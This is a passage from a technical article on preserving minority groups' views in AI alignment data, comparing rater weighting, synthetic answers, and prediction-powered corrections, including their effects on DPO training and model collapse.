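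When the groups' preferences are far enough apart, each reply's share approaches its group's share of the selections. Falahati and colleagues prove that this outcome is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to define a fair compromise. Each group's gain is how much better it does than if the other group always had its way. The solution maximizes the product of the two gains, each raised to the power of the group's weight. If the faith reply appears with probability $\alpha$, the gains are proportional to $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With a 70/30 split of the selections, the product $\alpha^{0.7}(1-\alpha)^{0.3}$ is largest at $\alpha = 0.7$, the faith group's share of the selections.

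Their experiments suggest that minorities can be more fragile than this. The researchers repeatedly retrained an image model, choosing which images to keep according to two preferences for different types of object. They measured variety by the entropy of the types, which is zero if every image shows the same type. Entropy was 1.10 when the preferences had equal influence and 0.79 when the split was 60/40, but only 0.04 at 70/30. An exact 70/30 mix of two types would score 0.61, so a preference that governed 30% of the selections had almost no lasting effect. The rewards may have been too close together for the minority's favourite to survive. With five equally influential preferences, entropy rose to 1.69. In a test with GPT-2, two preferences for different lengths of text kept the lengths varied, more so when the preferred lengths were further apart.

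Developers need to keep each group's preferences separate when selecting alignment data. Suppose a developer weights raters perfectly but trains one reward model on their average. If 70% prefer the faith reply by three points and 30% prefer the secular reply by three points, the faith reply scores 1.2 points higher on average. Filtering by that score multiplies the odds of the faith reply by 3.3 each round, so the secular reply soon disappears. If the developer instead used each group's own reward to select that group's share of the replies, the secular reply would stay at about 28%.

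### Training several models on one another's output

Most collapse experiments follow a single model. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether several models could correct one another's errors. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its own portion. Each copy then generated text, and the researchers pooled and shuffled the output and divided it among the copies for the next round. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125m and another ten with GPT-2.

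A single model trained on all the data did best only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten, a group of four models had the best average score at predicting real Wikipedia text. The group of 16 started badly because each model had seen so little data, but it improved over time. With larger models of 350 million parameters, the single model declined faster, and the group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text also helped, but it mattered less than the number of models.

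Part of the benefit may come from dividing the data, which gives each model less to train on, rather than from diversity. Hodel and West suggest that once the generated text is poor enough, training on less of it does less harm. They also measured how well the models predict typical encyclopedia text, so the results don't show whether unusual opinions survive. Commercial models may also be too alike to correct one another, as the model-written debate essays suggested. The experiment supports using several different generators if a developer plans many rounds of training, but it gives no reason to expect those generators to supply a view that none of them expresses.

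### Narrowing in a single round

A model can end up with too little variety after one round of training, for reasons unrelated to collapse. For example, the PLURAL dataset kept much of the survey's variation, but the five country models that Agarwal and colleagues trained on it did not. On average, the real GLOBE profiles of two countries differ by 0.494 points per dimension. The models differed by 0.089 points, or 18% as much. With supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies instead of DPO, the figure was 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

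Agarwal and colleagues describe this as compression during training, and they cite other work in which preference training made models' answers less diverse. I think the models may instead have learned too little of what was in the data, which would explain the results at least as well. All five began as the same Llama model, so the 18% is variation that training created. The rise from 23% to 30% with a second pass supports this explanation but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

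On either reading, adding more human data to the mix would not necessarily help, because the dataset already contained the variation and the models did not learn it. The 18% also concerns differences between countries, so it doesn't show whether the Brazilian model still expresses the views of a Brazilian minority. DPO's tendency to turn a modest majority into near-unanimity gives some reason to doubt that the model does.

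In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested single rounds of supervised fine-tuning on question answering and story completion. Models trained only on generated data always did worse than models trained on the same amount of real data. More varied generated data generally helped, and adding a moderately varied set improved results when real examples were scarce. But the most varied data could make results worse if its content had drifted away from the real data. So developers can't correct a generator's narrow output just by asking for as much variety as possible.

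Text can also narrow before any training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, feeding each version back in. When a model always chose its most likely wording, it soon fell into a loop. One loop alternated between "begin" and "start" while the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Random sampling produced many more versions. The researchers studied changes in wording and did not track opinions, but a pipeline that passes each reply through several rewrites has the same structure.

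### What turns a one-off addition into a loop

In the single-round case, a developer adds synthetic pairs once, keeps all the human pairs and trains one model. The experiments on repeated replacement provide little evidence about that model. The more immediate risks are that nobody who supplied the seed answers holds the minority views, that the generator misstates those views, and that DPO trains them out of the model.

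Dohmatob and colleagues' formula applies, but the overall synthetic share can be misleading. Synthetic pairs might make up 5% of a dataset but 100% of its Kenyan data. A model trained on that dataset would reproduce all of the generator's error for Kenyans, but only a small part of its error for the population as a whole.

A consistent error compounds, however, if the trained model generates the data for its successor. Suppose two groups' support for the faith reply truly differs by 40 points, and a generator preserves 80% of the difference it learns. After one round, the synthetic answers differ by 32 points. If every model trains only on the previous one's answers, 13 points remain after five rounds and 4 after ten. A larger dataset would not slow this down. The assumed 80% is also high, since the typical model in the test of American survey respondents preserved only about a fifth of group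 differences.

Including human answers in every round stops the difference from vanishing, but a small share may not preserve much of it. In this example, the difference settles at 14 points if human answers make up 10% of each round's data, and at 33 if they make up half. Shumailov and colleagues found that 10% real text was nearly enough, but they measured how well a model predicts typical text, not how well it preserves differences between groups. Generating each new dataset from the original survey answers would be safer than generating it from the last model's opinions. The difference would then stay at 32 points, provided the generator itself did not get worse.

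It also matters which model each round of training starts from. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes between restarting every round from the same base model and continuing from the previous round's model. Restarting prevents parameter changes from accumulating, though the synthetic data can still shift from round to round. Continuing lets both kinds of change accumulate, and the paper describes it as closer to how such loops work in practice.

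A developer can also contribute to repeated training on synthetic data without intending to. Language models already write and judge much of the data that developers train on, and Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that generated content made up about 30% of the internet in 2025. The model that generates a one-off dataset has probably learned from earlier models' output. If the new pairs go online without a label, later models may learn from them as though they came from people. Developers can at least preserve the minority views in the original data by recording which pairs people wrote or judged and keeping those pairs in every later round.

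## Weighting and synthetic data compared for a small or missing group

In the pool of 1,000 raters, 50 people belong to a group that makes up 30% of the population. A developer could raise the group's influence to 30% by giving each of them a weight of 6 or by having a generator answer for the group. The methods differ in how accurately they capture what the group prefers.

### The break-even rule

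With weighting, the estimate for the group still rests on 50 people. If individual answers have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error from $n$ people chosen at random is $\sigma^2/n$. A generator can write so many answers that chance hardly matters, which leaves only its bias $b$. Synthetic answers are therefore more accurate only if

$$|b| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The bias then has to be below 7.1 percentage points to beat 50 raters, and below 2.2 points to beat 500. Solving for $n$ gives the number of raters whose answers would be as accurate as the generator's, $\sigma^2/b^2$:

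| Generator's bias | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 |
| 4 points | 156 |
| 10 points | 25 |
| 18 points | 8 |

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a test in which synthetic answers were within about 4 points of the truth on one frequently polled question, but 9.8 to 18.2 points off on new questions about immigration. By this rule, the generator was worth about 156 raters on the familiar question and 8 to 26 on the new ones. Developers mostly need help with new questions, because polls already cover the familiar ones.

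The rule overrates human data if the raters are volunteers. Suppose the people who sign up differ from the rest of their group by 6 points, about the error that Pew found in online panels even after careful weighting. A generator then beats 50 volunteers if its bias is below 9.3 points, and 500 volunteers if its bias is below 6.4. Recruiting more people from the same platform can't bring that threshold below 6.

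The relevant $n$ may also be smaller than the number of raters in the dataset. If only 5 of the 50 raters talked to a chatbot about grief, the threshold for that topic is 22 points. Preference training can carry over some information from other topics, but a generator is most likely to outperform weighting on topics that the group's raters barely touched.

### The best mixture

A developer can also combine the two sources. Let $w$ be the share of the group's weight that goes to synthetic answers. Hou and Wang give a general formula for the squared error of such a mixture. If the synthetic answers have negligible variance and their errors are unrelated to those of the raters, it reduces to

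$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + w^2 b^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad w^* = \frac{k}{n+k}, \quad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

Here $k$ is the equivalent number of raters from the table. With a bias of 10 points, $k$ is 25, so the best mixture for 50 raters is one third synthetic (25/75). This mixture is as accurate as 75 raters would be. For 500 raters, the best synthetic share is under 5%.

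Developers who ignore bias will use far too much synthetic data. If they add 1,000 synthetic respondents to the 50 raters and count everyone equally, the synthetic share is 95%. Weighting each source by its statistical precision gives the same figure, because precision measures only random error. The last column below assumes that the group is really split evenly and that the data are off by the typical error. It shows how much DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and trained to the exact minimum of its loss, would then multiply the odds of one reply.

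| Data for the group | Synthetic share | Typical error | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 raters | 0% | 7.1 points | 17 times |
| Best mixture | 33% | 5.8 points | 10 times |
| Everyone counted equally | 95% | 9.6 points | 50 times |
| 1,000 synthetic respondents | 100% | 10.1 points | 61 times |

Giving synthetic respondents the same weight as real raters is worse than using no synthetic data. To get the best mixture in training, the developer would give each of the 1,000 synthetic respondents a fortieth of a real rater's weight, so that together they count as 25 people.

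Nobody knows the generator's bias in advance, and 50 raters can't measure it well, because the difference between their average and the generator's has a margin of error of about 14 points. Overestimating the bias is safer than underestimating it. If the true bias is 10 points and the developer assumes 20, the mixture is 11% synthetic and is still more accurate than the raters alone, with a typical error of 6.4 points. If the developer assumes 5, the mixture is two-thirds synthetic and no more accurate than the raters alone.

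### When nobody from the group took part

Weighting is impossible when a group has no respondents in the data. A developer can instead use the population average, estimate the group's views from similar groups, generate synthetic answers, or find some members of the group to ask.

When the population average is used as an estimate for a group, its error is the difference between the group and the average. The same formula converts that error into an equivalent sample size. If the group differs from the average by 2.5 points, the average is as accurate as a sample of 400 group members. If the difference is 20 points, it is only as accurate as a sample of 6. The average is therefore a strong alternative for groups defined by sex or age within a country, which often differ little from it, but may be a poor one for a missing country.

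A generator can be less accurate than the average, as Ratto's models were. Suppose it gets the average right but multiplies the group's real difference from the average, $\delta$, by $m$. Its error is then $|m-1|\,\delta$, compared with $\delta$ for the average, so it is more accurate only if $m$ is between 0 and 2. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that four models exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold, in which case the average would be at least as accurate. A model that shrinks differences to a fifth of their size would be slightly more accurate than the average, as long as it got the overall level right.

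Chen and colleagues also tested something close to estimating from similar groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models predict individuals' answers, and compared the predictions with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Newer models have since replaced all four, but in this test the more capable ones stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. The comparison favours pooling, though, because the table contained answers from the groups it was predicting. An empty cell has no such answers, so a pooled estimate for a missing country would have to rely on the country's neighbours.

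Even a handful of real people can do better than a generator. In *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025), six models answered 15 questions on economic views and wellbeing as people from Argentina, China, the UK and the US. The researchers compared the models' averages with those of small random samples from the World Values Survey:

| People sampled | How often their average was closer to the truth |
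|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

Real recruits would not be a random sample, but Ivetta and colleagues also tested deliberately skewed samples, such as three upper-class people with only primary education. Most of these samples beat the models more than half the time.

Asking a few people is often affordable. Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan $8 an hour, so an hour each from 25 people would cost $200 before fees. They also planned to recruit in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform had too few participants there. Where recruits are scarce, developers can at least spend the budget on the groups for which the generator does worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found in simulations that this helps most when a group makes up less than 10% of the data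 and the model's error rates differ between groups by more than 20%.

### Comparisons in preference training

No one appears to have published an experiment in which one model is trained on reweighted raters, another is trained on synthetic pairs for the same group, and members of that group say which model suits them better. The closest studies each include only one of the two methods.

Agarwal and colleagues compared DPO on their synthetic pairs with DPO on Community Alignment's human pairs, but they didn't reweight the human data. The two datasets also cover different prompts, so a difference between the models could come from the topics.

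*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used only real data. It trained a separate copy of a general reward model on PRISM pairs from each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. On pairs from other participants in the same country, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by 9 points for Mexico but fell by 2 points for South Africa.

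Oh and colleagues also tried weights, but not survey weights. The more strongly the general model disagreed with a participant's choice, the less that pair counted, on the theory that extreme disagreement may reflect carelessness or a harmful preference. Used alone, these weights gave 61.1%. Combined with a filter that removed most pairs on which the general model already agreed, they gave 63.4% after tuning. But on the test pairs where the general model and the country's participants disagreed, ordinary training got 27.4% right and the weights alone got only 18.2%. Oh and colleagues don't regard a higher score on those pairs as necessarily better. But for a developer trying to represent a missing viewpoint, those disagreements are much of what makes the group's data useful, and these weights reduce their influence.

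Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing synthetic answers on people's judgments. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, they had language models rate texts as if they were people with given demographics. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted individual ratings of offensiveness, toxicity and chatbot safety better than guessing the dataset's average did. It did worse than the average for politeness and for doctors' communication with patients. The average is a weak baseline because it ignores the text being rated.

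The researchers then added synthetic ratings to the real ones when training a smaller model to predict each person's rating. One version gave more weight to synthetic ratings from rare groups and from personas whose ratings had matched real ones. Synthetic ratings helped with offensiveness and safety, where randomly chosen personas worked better than carefully selected ones. They didn't help with doctors' communication, and the researchers attribute this to how much those ratings depend on personal experience. Preferences about grief or religion may be more like ratings of doctors' communication than ratings of offensiveness or safety. The researchers didn't test reweighting the real raters without adding synthetic data.

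### Comparisons in classification

In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) compared the methods directly in classification, where each example has a known answer. Their task was to predict which heart-failure patients would die in hospital, and they used weighting, resampling, SMOTE and CTGAN to give small racial and ethnic groups more influence. SMOTE creates new records by interpolating between similar real ones, and CTGAN is a neural network that learns to imitate real records.

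In simulations with two groups, weighting, resampling, SMOTE and CTGAN did nothing but add noise when the same rule predicted outcomes in both groups. When the rules differed, the first three helped the smaller group, and CTGAN helped much less. On hospital data, none of the four consistently improved how well the models ranked patients by risk. One hospital's training data contained only 45 admissions of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, and the other's only 79 of American Indian or Alaska Native patients. CTGAN raised the share of deaths that some models correctly predicted by 4 to 13 percentage points for some groups, but the gain disappeared when the researchers tuned the models' cut-offs for accuracy. Kumar and Rose suggest considering weighting and resampling as simpler alternatives to synthetic data.

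Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, got results more favourable to synthetic data. They measured the gap between two groups in the share of actual positives that a classifier identifies. In 200 simulated runs, making all combinations of group and outcome count equally reduced the average gap from 28.0 points to 23.6 with weighting and 21.4 with SMOTE. When an algorithm instead searched for the best amount to add to each combination, the gap fell to 16.7 with weighting and 14.5 with SMOTE, so choosing the right amount mattered more than choosing the method. SMOTE and a diffusion model also generally beat weighting on real criminal-justice records.

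In Ma and colleagues' theory, a perfect generator has exactly the same effect as reweighting, because it changes only how much each combination counts. So SMOTE's advantage must come from how it behaves in small samples, perhaps because it spreads a group's influence over many slightly different records. SMOTE uses no information about the group beyond the real records it starts from. A language model adds outside information, which could be right or wrong, so we can't use these results to predict how well it would represent a group.

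Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, tested text generated by language models as extra training data for sorting text into categories such as topics or emotions. The paper compared six ways of generating this text with EmbSMOTE, a method that reuses real examples from the same category. Across seven datasets, the generation methods beat EmbSMOTE in 2 of 42 comparisons, tied in 16 and lost in 24. The largest losses came on a dataset of 28 emotions, some with as few as three examples. On that dataset, EmbSMOTE scored 0.292 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.257 for the best generation method and 0.182 for training without extra data.

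Generation's one advantage was on six of the rarest emotions, where two methods that generated new text occasionally scored between 0.07 and 0.33, while reusing or slightly altering real examples always scored zero. These emotions are the nearest equivalent of a missing group, so the result suggests that a generator can help when there are almost no real examples to amplify. However, most of the tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a model is probably better at imitating how people express grief than at predicting what Kenyans want from a chatbot.

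### Choosing between them

Both methods can also do harm when the group is present. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) warns that reweighting amplifies any unusual members of a small group, so a model may learn their quirks. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted outcome was more common. Generating synthetic data takes more computing time. Inoshita's most elaborate method took about an hour on a high-end chip for each training run, compared with 13 seconds to train the classifier. Developers will probably spend more on finding enough members of the group to check the answers.

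| | Weighting | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Group too small in the data | Corrects its share, but its views still rest on the same few people | Helps if the bias is small or the synthetic share is low |
| Group missing | Impossible without borrowing from other groups | Possible, but of unknown accuracy |
| Volunteers unlike the rest of their group | Helps only if the weights include the trait that sets them apart | Helps only if the generator is less biased than the volunteers |
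| No reply expresses the group's view | No help | Can write such replies for real raters to judge |
| Data needed | Population shares and raters' traits | Profiles, ideally with real answers, and some of the group's own answers as a check |
| Typical failure | A few unusual raters dominate | Consistent errors that look precise |
| Main cost | Lost precision | Computing and human checks |

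## Using human answers to correct synthetic ones

The best mixture of human and synthetic answers depends on the generator's bias. A developer can estimate this bias by having the generator predict the answers of people who have already answered for themselves. If its predictions for them are 15 points too low on average, they are probably about 15 points too low for the rest of the population, so the developer can add 15 points to the overall estimate.

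Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1970s and call it the difference estimator. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same calculation in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas for an average are identical.

### Adding back the average error

Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the faith reply and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the generator's prediction for that person. The developer has $N$ profiles from the target population and a random sample of $n$ people from the same population who have answered. The estimate is

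$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a generator predicts 35% support for the faith reply across 10,000 profiles. In a sample of 100 people, 52% prefer that reply, but the generator predicted 37% for them. The corrected estimate is 35 + (52 − 37), or 50%. This is 2 points below the human average because the generator predicted 2 points more support in the sample than across the profiles, a sign that the sample happened to include slightly too many people inclined toward the faith reply.

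Biased predictions do no harm to the average, because $f$ enters twice with opposite signs:

$$\begin{aligned} E[\hat\theta] &= E[f] + E[Y - f] \\ &= E[f] + E[Y] - E[f] = E[Y] \end{aligned}$$

The proof requires that the people and the profiles come from the same population, and that the generator has not learned from the human answers used for the correction. If it has, its errors on those people will look too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this reuse of answers double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. According to Tigre and Souto, Song and colleagues found that double-dipping reduced the share of intervals containing the true value from 90% to 47%.

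Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

Adding profiles shrinks only the second term. The first depends on how well the generator predicts which people prefer the faith reply, and if it does this badly, $Y - f$ varies more than $Y$. The usual remedy is to multiply every prediction by a number $\gamma$, chosen to minimize the variance. When $\gamma$ is 0, the estimate is the human average. Machine-learning researchers call the tuned version PPI++, and Mozer shows that it matches another old survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

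The table assumes unlimited profiles and a generator that gives each one a yes-or-no answer, with both people and generator evenly split:

| Correlation between synthetic and human answers | 100 people count as, untuned | 100 people count as, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 83 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |

The untuned version is less precise than using the human answers alone when the correlation $R$ between human and synthetic answers is below 0.5. With the tuned version, $n$ people give as much precision as $n/(1-R^2)$ people would without the synthetic answers.

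### One estimator for weights and predictions

A skewed human sample gives a skewed correction, so survey weights belong in the correction too. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j a_j f_j}{\sum_j a_j} + \frac{\sum_i w_i (Y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_j$ are the weights on the profiles and $w_i$ the survey weights on the people who answered.

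In the pool of 1,000 raters, the true support is 52%. Suppose the generator makes these errors:

| | Share of population | Share of pool | True support | Predicted support | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented group | 30% | 5% | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Everyone else | 70% | 95% | 40% | 45% | −5 |

With the profiles in the right proportions, the average prediction is 49.5%. The weighted correction is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = +2.5 points, which brings the estimate to the true 52%. Without survey weights, the correction would be −3.75 points and the estimate would be 45.75%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 49.5%.

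Cell weighting is a special case of this estimator. If the prediction for each person is the average answer in their cell of the human sample, the errors in every cell sum to zero, and the estimate reduces to the cell averages weighted by population share. A generator replaces those averages with predictions that can draw on more information about each person.

### Volunteers and the doubly robust version

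With volunteers, the developer has to estimate each person's chance of answering. Tigre and Souto use an estimator for this case that starts with a list of $M$ invited people:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\hat\mu_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_i)\right]$$

$R_i$ is 1 if person $i$ answered and 0 if not, and $\hat\pi_i$ is the estimated chance of answering. The predicted answer $\hat\mu_i$ comes from a model fitted to the people who did answer, with the generator's prediction as one of its inputs. If the true values are $\pi_i$ and $\mu_i$, the bias is the average of

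$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi_i}\right)(\hat\mu_i - \mu_i)$$

The method is doubly robust, meaning its bias is zero if either the estimated chances of answering or the predicted answers are right. When both are wrong, the bias comes from multiplying their errors. For example, if the true chances are 80% of the estimated ones and the predictions are 10 points too high, the result is off by 2 points.

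The method needs everyone on the list to have some chance of answering. Like weighting, it assumes that volunteers think like similar people who don't answer. Tigre and Souto also require the full invitation list, which a developer who buys answers from a platform may not have. Hou and Wang's version needs only the make-up of the population, but it makes the same assumption about volunteers.

In Tigre and Souto's simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 when one of the two models was right. However, when only the answer model was right, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When the chance of answering depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value.

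On the platform with the secular pensioners, correction could even make a good generator's estimate worse. True support is 70% among all over-50s but only 50% among those who signed up. Suppose the generator predicts 65% for over-50s, whether or not they signed up. Correction uses the volunteers' answers as the truth, so it subtracts 15 points and lowers the estimate to 50%. Hou and Wang suggest reporting a bound in such cases. If the generator's average error among volunteers may differ by up to 20 points from its error among everyone in that age group, and the group is half the population, the overall estimate could be wrong by up to 10 points.

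### Measured gains

Wei and Zhu measured the gains on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. The profiles came from a census survey with over three million records, which included age, education, occupation and income. They compared language models with statistical models trained on people's answers. The figures show the average increase in effective sample size:

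| Source of predictions | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on other people in the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

With the best language model, 1,000 people's opinions become as informative as those of 1,028. For differences in opinion between demographic groups, the average gains were between 1% and 3.3%, whichever method made the predictions.

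A newer language model may do better with the same profiles, but probably not by much. The statistical model learned from nearly 47,000 earlier respondents and gained only 7.5% on opinions, which suggests that the traits in the profiles leave most of the variation in opinion unexplained. Language models have an advantage on new questions, for which no past answers exist. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

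Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested corrections based on 100 people's answers to three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the four ways of generating answers had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. Tuned correction reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%. It also increased effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average across the three questions. The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question, from a generator that had descriptions of each person's past eating habits. Untuned correction reduced effective sample size every time, by 32% to 43% on average, so estimates from 100 people plus a generator were about as precise as estimates from roughly 60 people alone.

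The answers from the 100 people account for most of the fall in error. The tuned $\gamma$ averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to simple averages of the human answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best $\gamma$ was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another.

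These gains are much smaller than those from the best mixture in the comparison with weighting, where a generator with a 10-point bias made 50 raters as good as 75. That calculation assumed the developer knew the size of the bias. With PPI, the developer doesn't need to know it in advance, but has to estimate it from the same few people, which loses much of the generator's potential benefit. Augmentation therefore brings a modest gain, which can save some interviews in a large survey but can't make a small panel as informative as a large one.

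### Dividing the budget

Once a developer has many more profiles than people, it should spend any further money on recruiting people. In an example from Hou and Wang with a correlation of 0.6, 100 people and 900 profiles are about as informative as 148 people. Unlimited profiles would raise that figure only to 156, while each extra person would raise it by about 1.5.

Developers can also use human answers to fine-tune the generator, but they must then keep those answers out of the correction. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the diet question between the two uses and found the smallest error with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but also more biased, and the results varied more between runs.

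Ye and Yoganarasimhan studied how to divide human answers among questions. If $A_q$ is the variance left in question $q$ after the best use of the generator, and $c_q$ is the cost of one answer, the number of answers should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{A_q / c_q}$$

Suppose a developer can afford 700 answers in total, split between two questions that cost the same per answer and have remaining variances of 0.25 and 0.04. The rule assigns 500 answers to the first question and 200 to the second, which reduces the total squared error by about 16% compared with an even split. To use the rule before collecting any answers, Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted $A_q$ from the wording of each question, using past surveys that a generator had also answered.

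Compared with splitting human answers evenly and using no generator, the full method cut squared error by 11.4% in one dataset and 10.5% in the other. PPI++ with an even split cut it by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so synthetic answers helped more with deciding where to collect human answers than with supplementing them. A developer could apply the same rule to groups of people, spending more of the recruiting budget on those whose answers the generator predicts worst.

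### Debiased preference training

A training loss is also an average, so the same correction works on it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO. They start with many pairs labelled by a language model and a few labelled by people. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, $\hat z$ the AI's choice and $z$ the human's, the corrected loss is

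$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{AI pairs}} \ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human pairs}} d_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The algorithm first has the AI label the human-labelled pairs too, so that each human choice can be compared with an AI choice. It then computes the density ratio $d_i$, which measures how much more likely the two replies in a human-labelled pair are to come from the source of the AI-labelled replies than from their own source. When the sources' probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of pair apart can estimate the ratio. Finally, the algorithm trains the model on the corrected loss in the usual way.

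The density ratio $d_i$ corrects for a different mix of replies. Multiplying it by the rater's survey weight would add a correction for a different mix of people to the same loss, but Xia and colleagues did not test this.

When the AI and the human agree, the bracket is zero and the human pair has no effect. When they disagree, let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the human's choice, in the units of the DPO loss. The correction then adds

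$$d_i\,[\log \sigma(-m) - \log \sigma(m)] = -d_i\,m$$

Suppose people are evenly split between the faith and secular replies, but the AI picks the faith reply only 35% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, exactly minimizing the loss on AI labels would cut the odds of the faith reply to about a five-hundredth of their starting value. The correction adds, on average, −0.15 times the faith reply's margin to the loss. This makes the average loss exactly what it would be with the 50/50 human labels, so minimizing it leaves the odds unchanged.

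The $-d_i m$ term also creates a risk because its push never fades, whereas in ordinary DPO the push from a pair fades once the model ranks the pair correctly. Only AI-labelled pairs with similar replies counteract it. With few human pairs, a large network could keep raising the margin on those where the AI and the human disagree, so developers should watch for this in long training runs.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on writing positive film reviews, summarizing posts and answering users. They gave the AI labeller a deliberate bias in each task, such as a preference for longer summaries, so that it agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Target labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat a comparison text:

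| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only, for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed 29% to 55% of the gap to training with all target labels. In the summary task, it helped even when target labels made up only 5% of the data (a win rate of 69.5%, compared with 67.1% without it). The density ratio contributed little there, since setting it to 1 reduced the win rate by only 0.6 points. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to image generators and reports the largest gains where synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

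Although the method is meant to correct synthetic answers with human ones, the target labels in this experiment came from a sentiment model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The same two models also judged the results in the table. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, debiasing still helped, but by only 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. The experiment shows that the method can correct a simple, consistent bias, such as a preference for longer text, but a generator's mistakes about religious Kenyans may not be so simple or consistent.

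The tables also don't include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels, so we can't tell how much the AI-labelled pairs added. In surveys, the gain over human answers alone was small.

### Small groups and individual records

Correcting for the overall average error can leave the estimates for every group wrong, because the generator's errors in different groups can cancel out and make the correction zero. Mozer shows that when a developer applies one pooled correction to two groups, the error in the estimated difference between them stays the same no matter how many human answers the developer collects. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet data, a pooled correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

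The alternative is to correct each group with its own members' answers, but that brings back the problem of small numbers. For the 50 raters in the pool of 1,000, a 2.8% gain in effective sample size would narrow the margin of error from 13.9 to 13.7 points. Wei and Zhu warn that with very few people, the correction becomes unstable and the usual intervals become unreliable.

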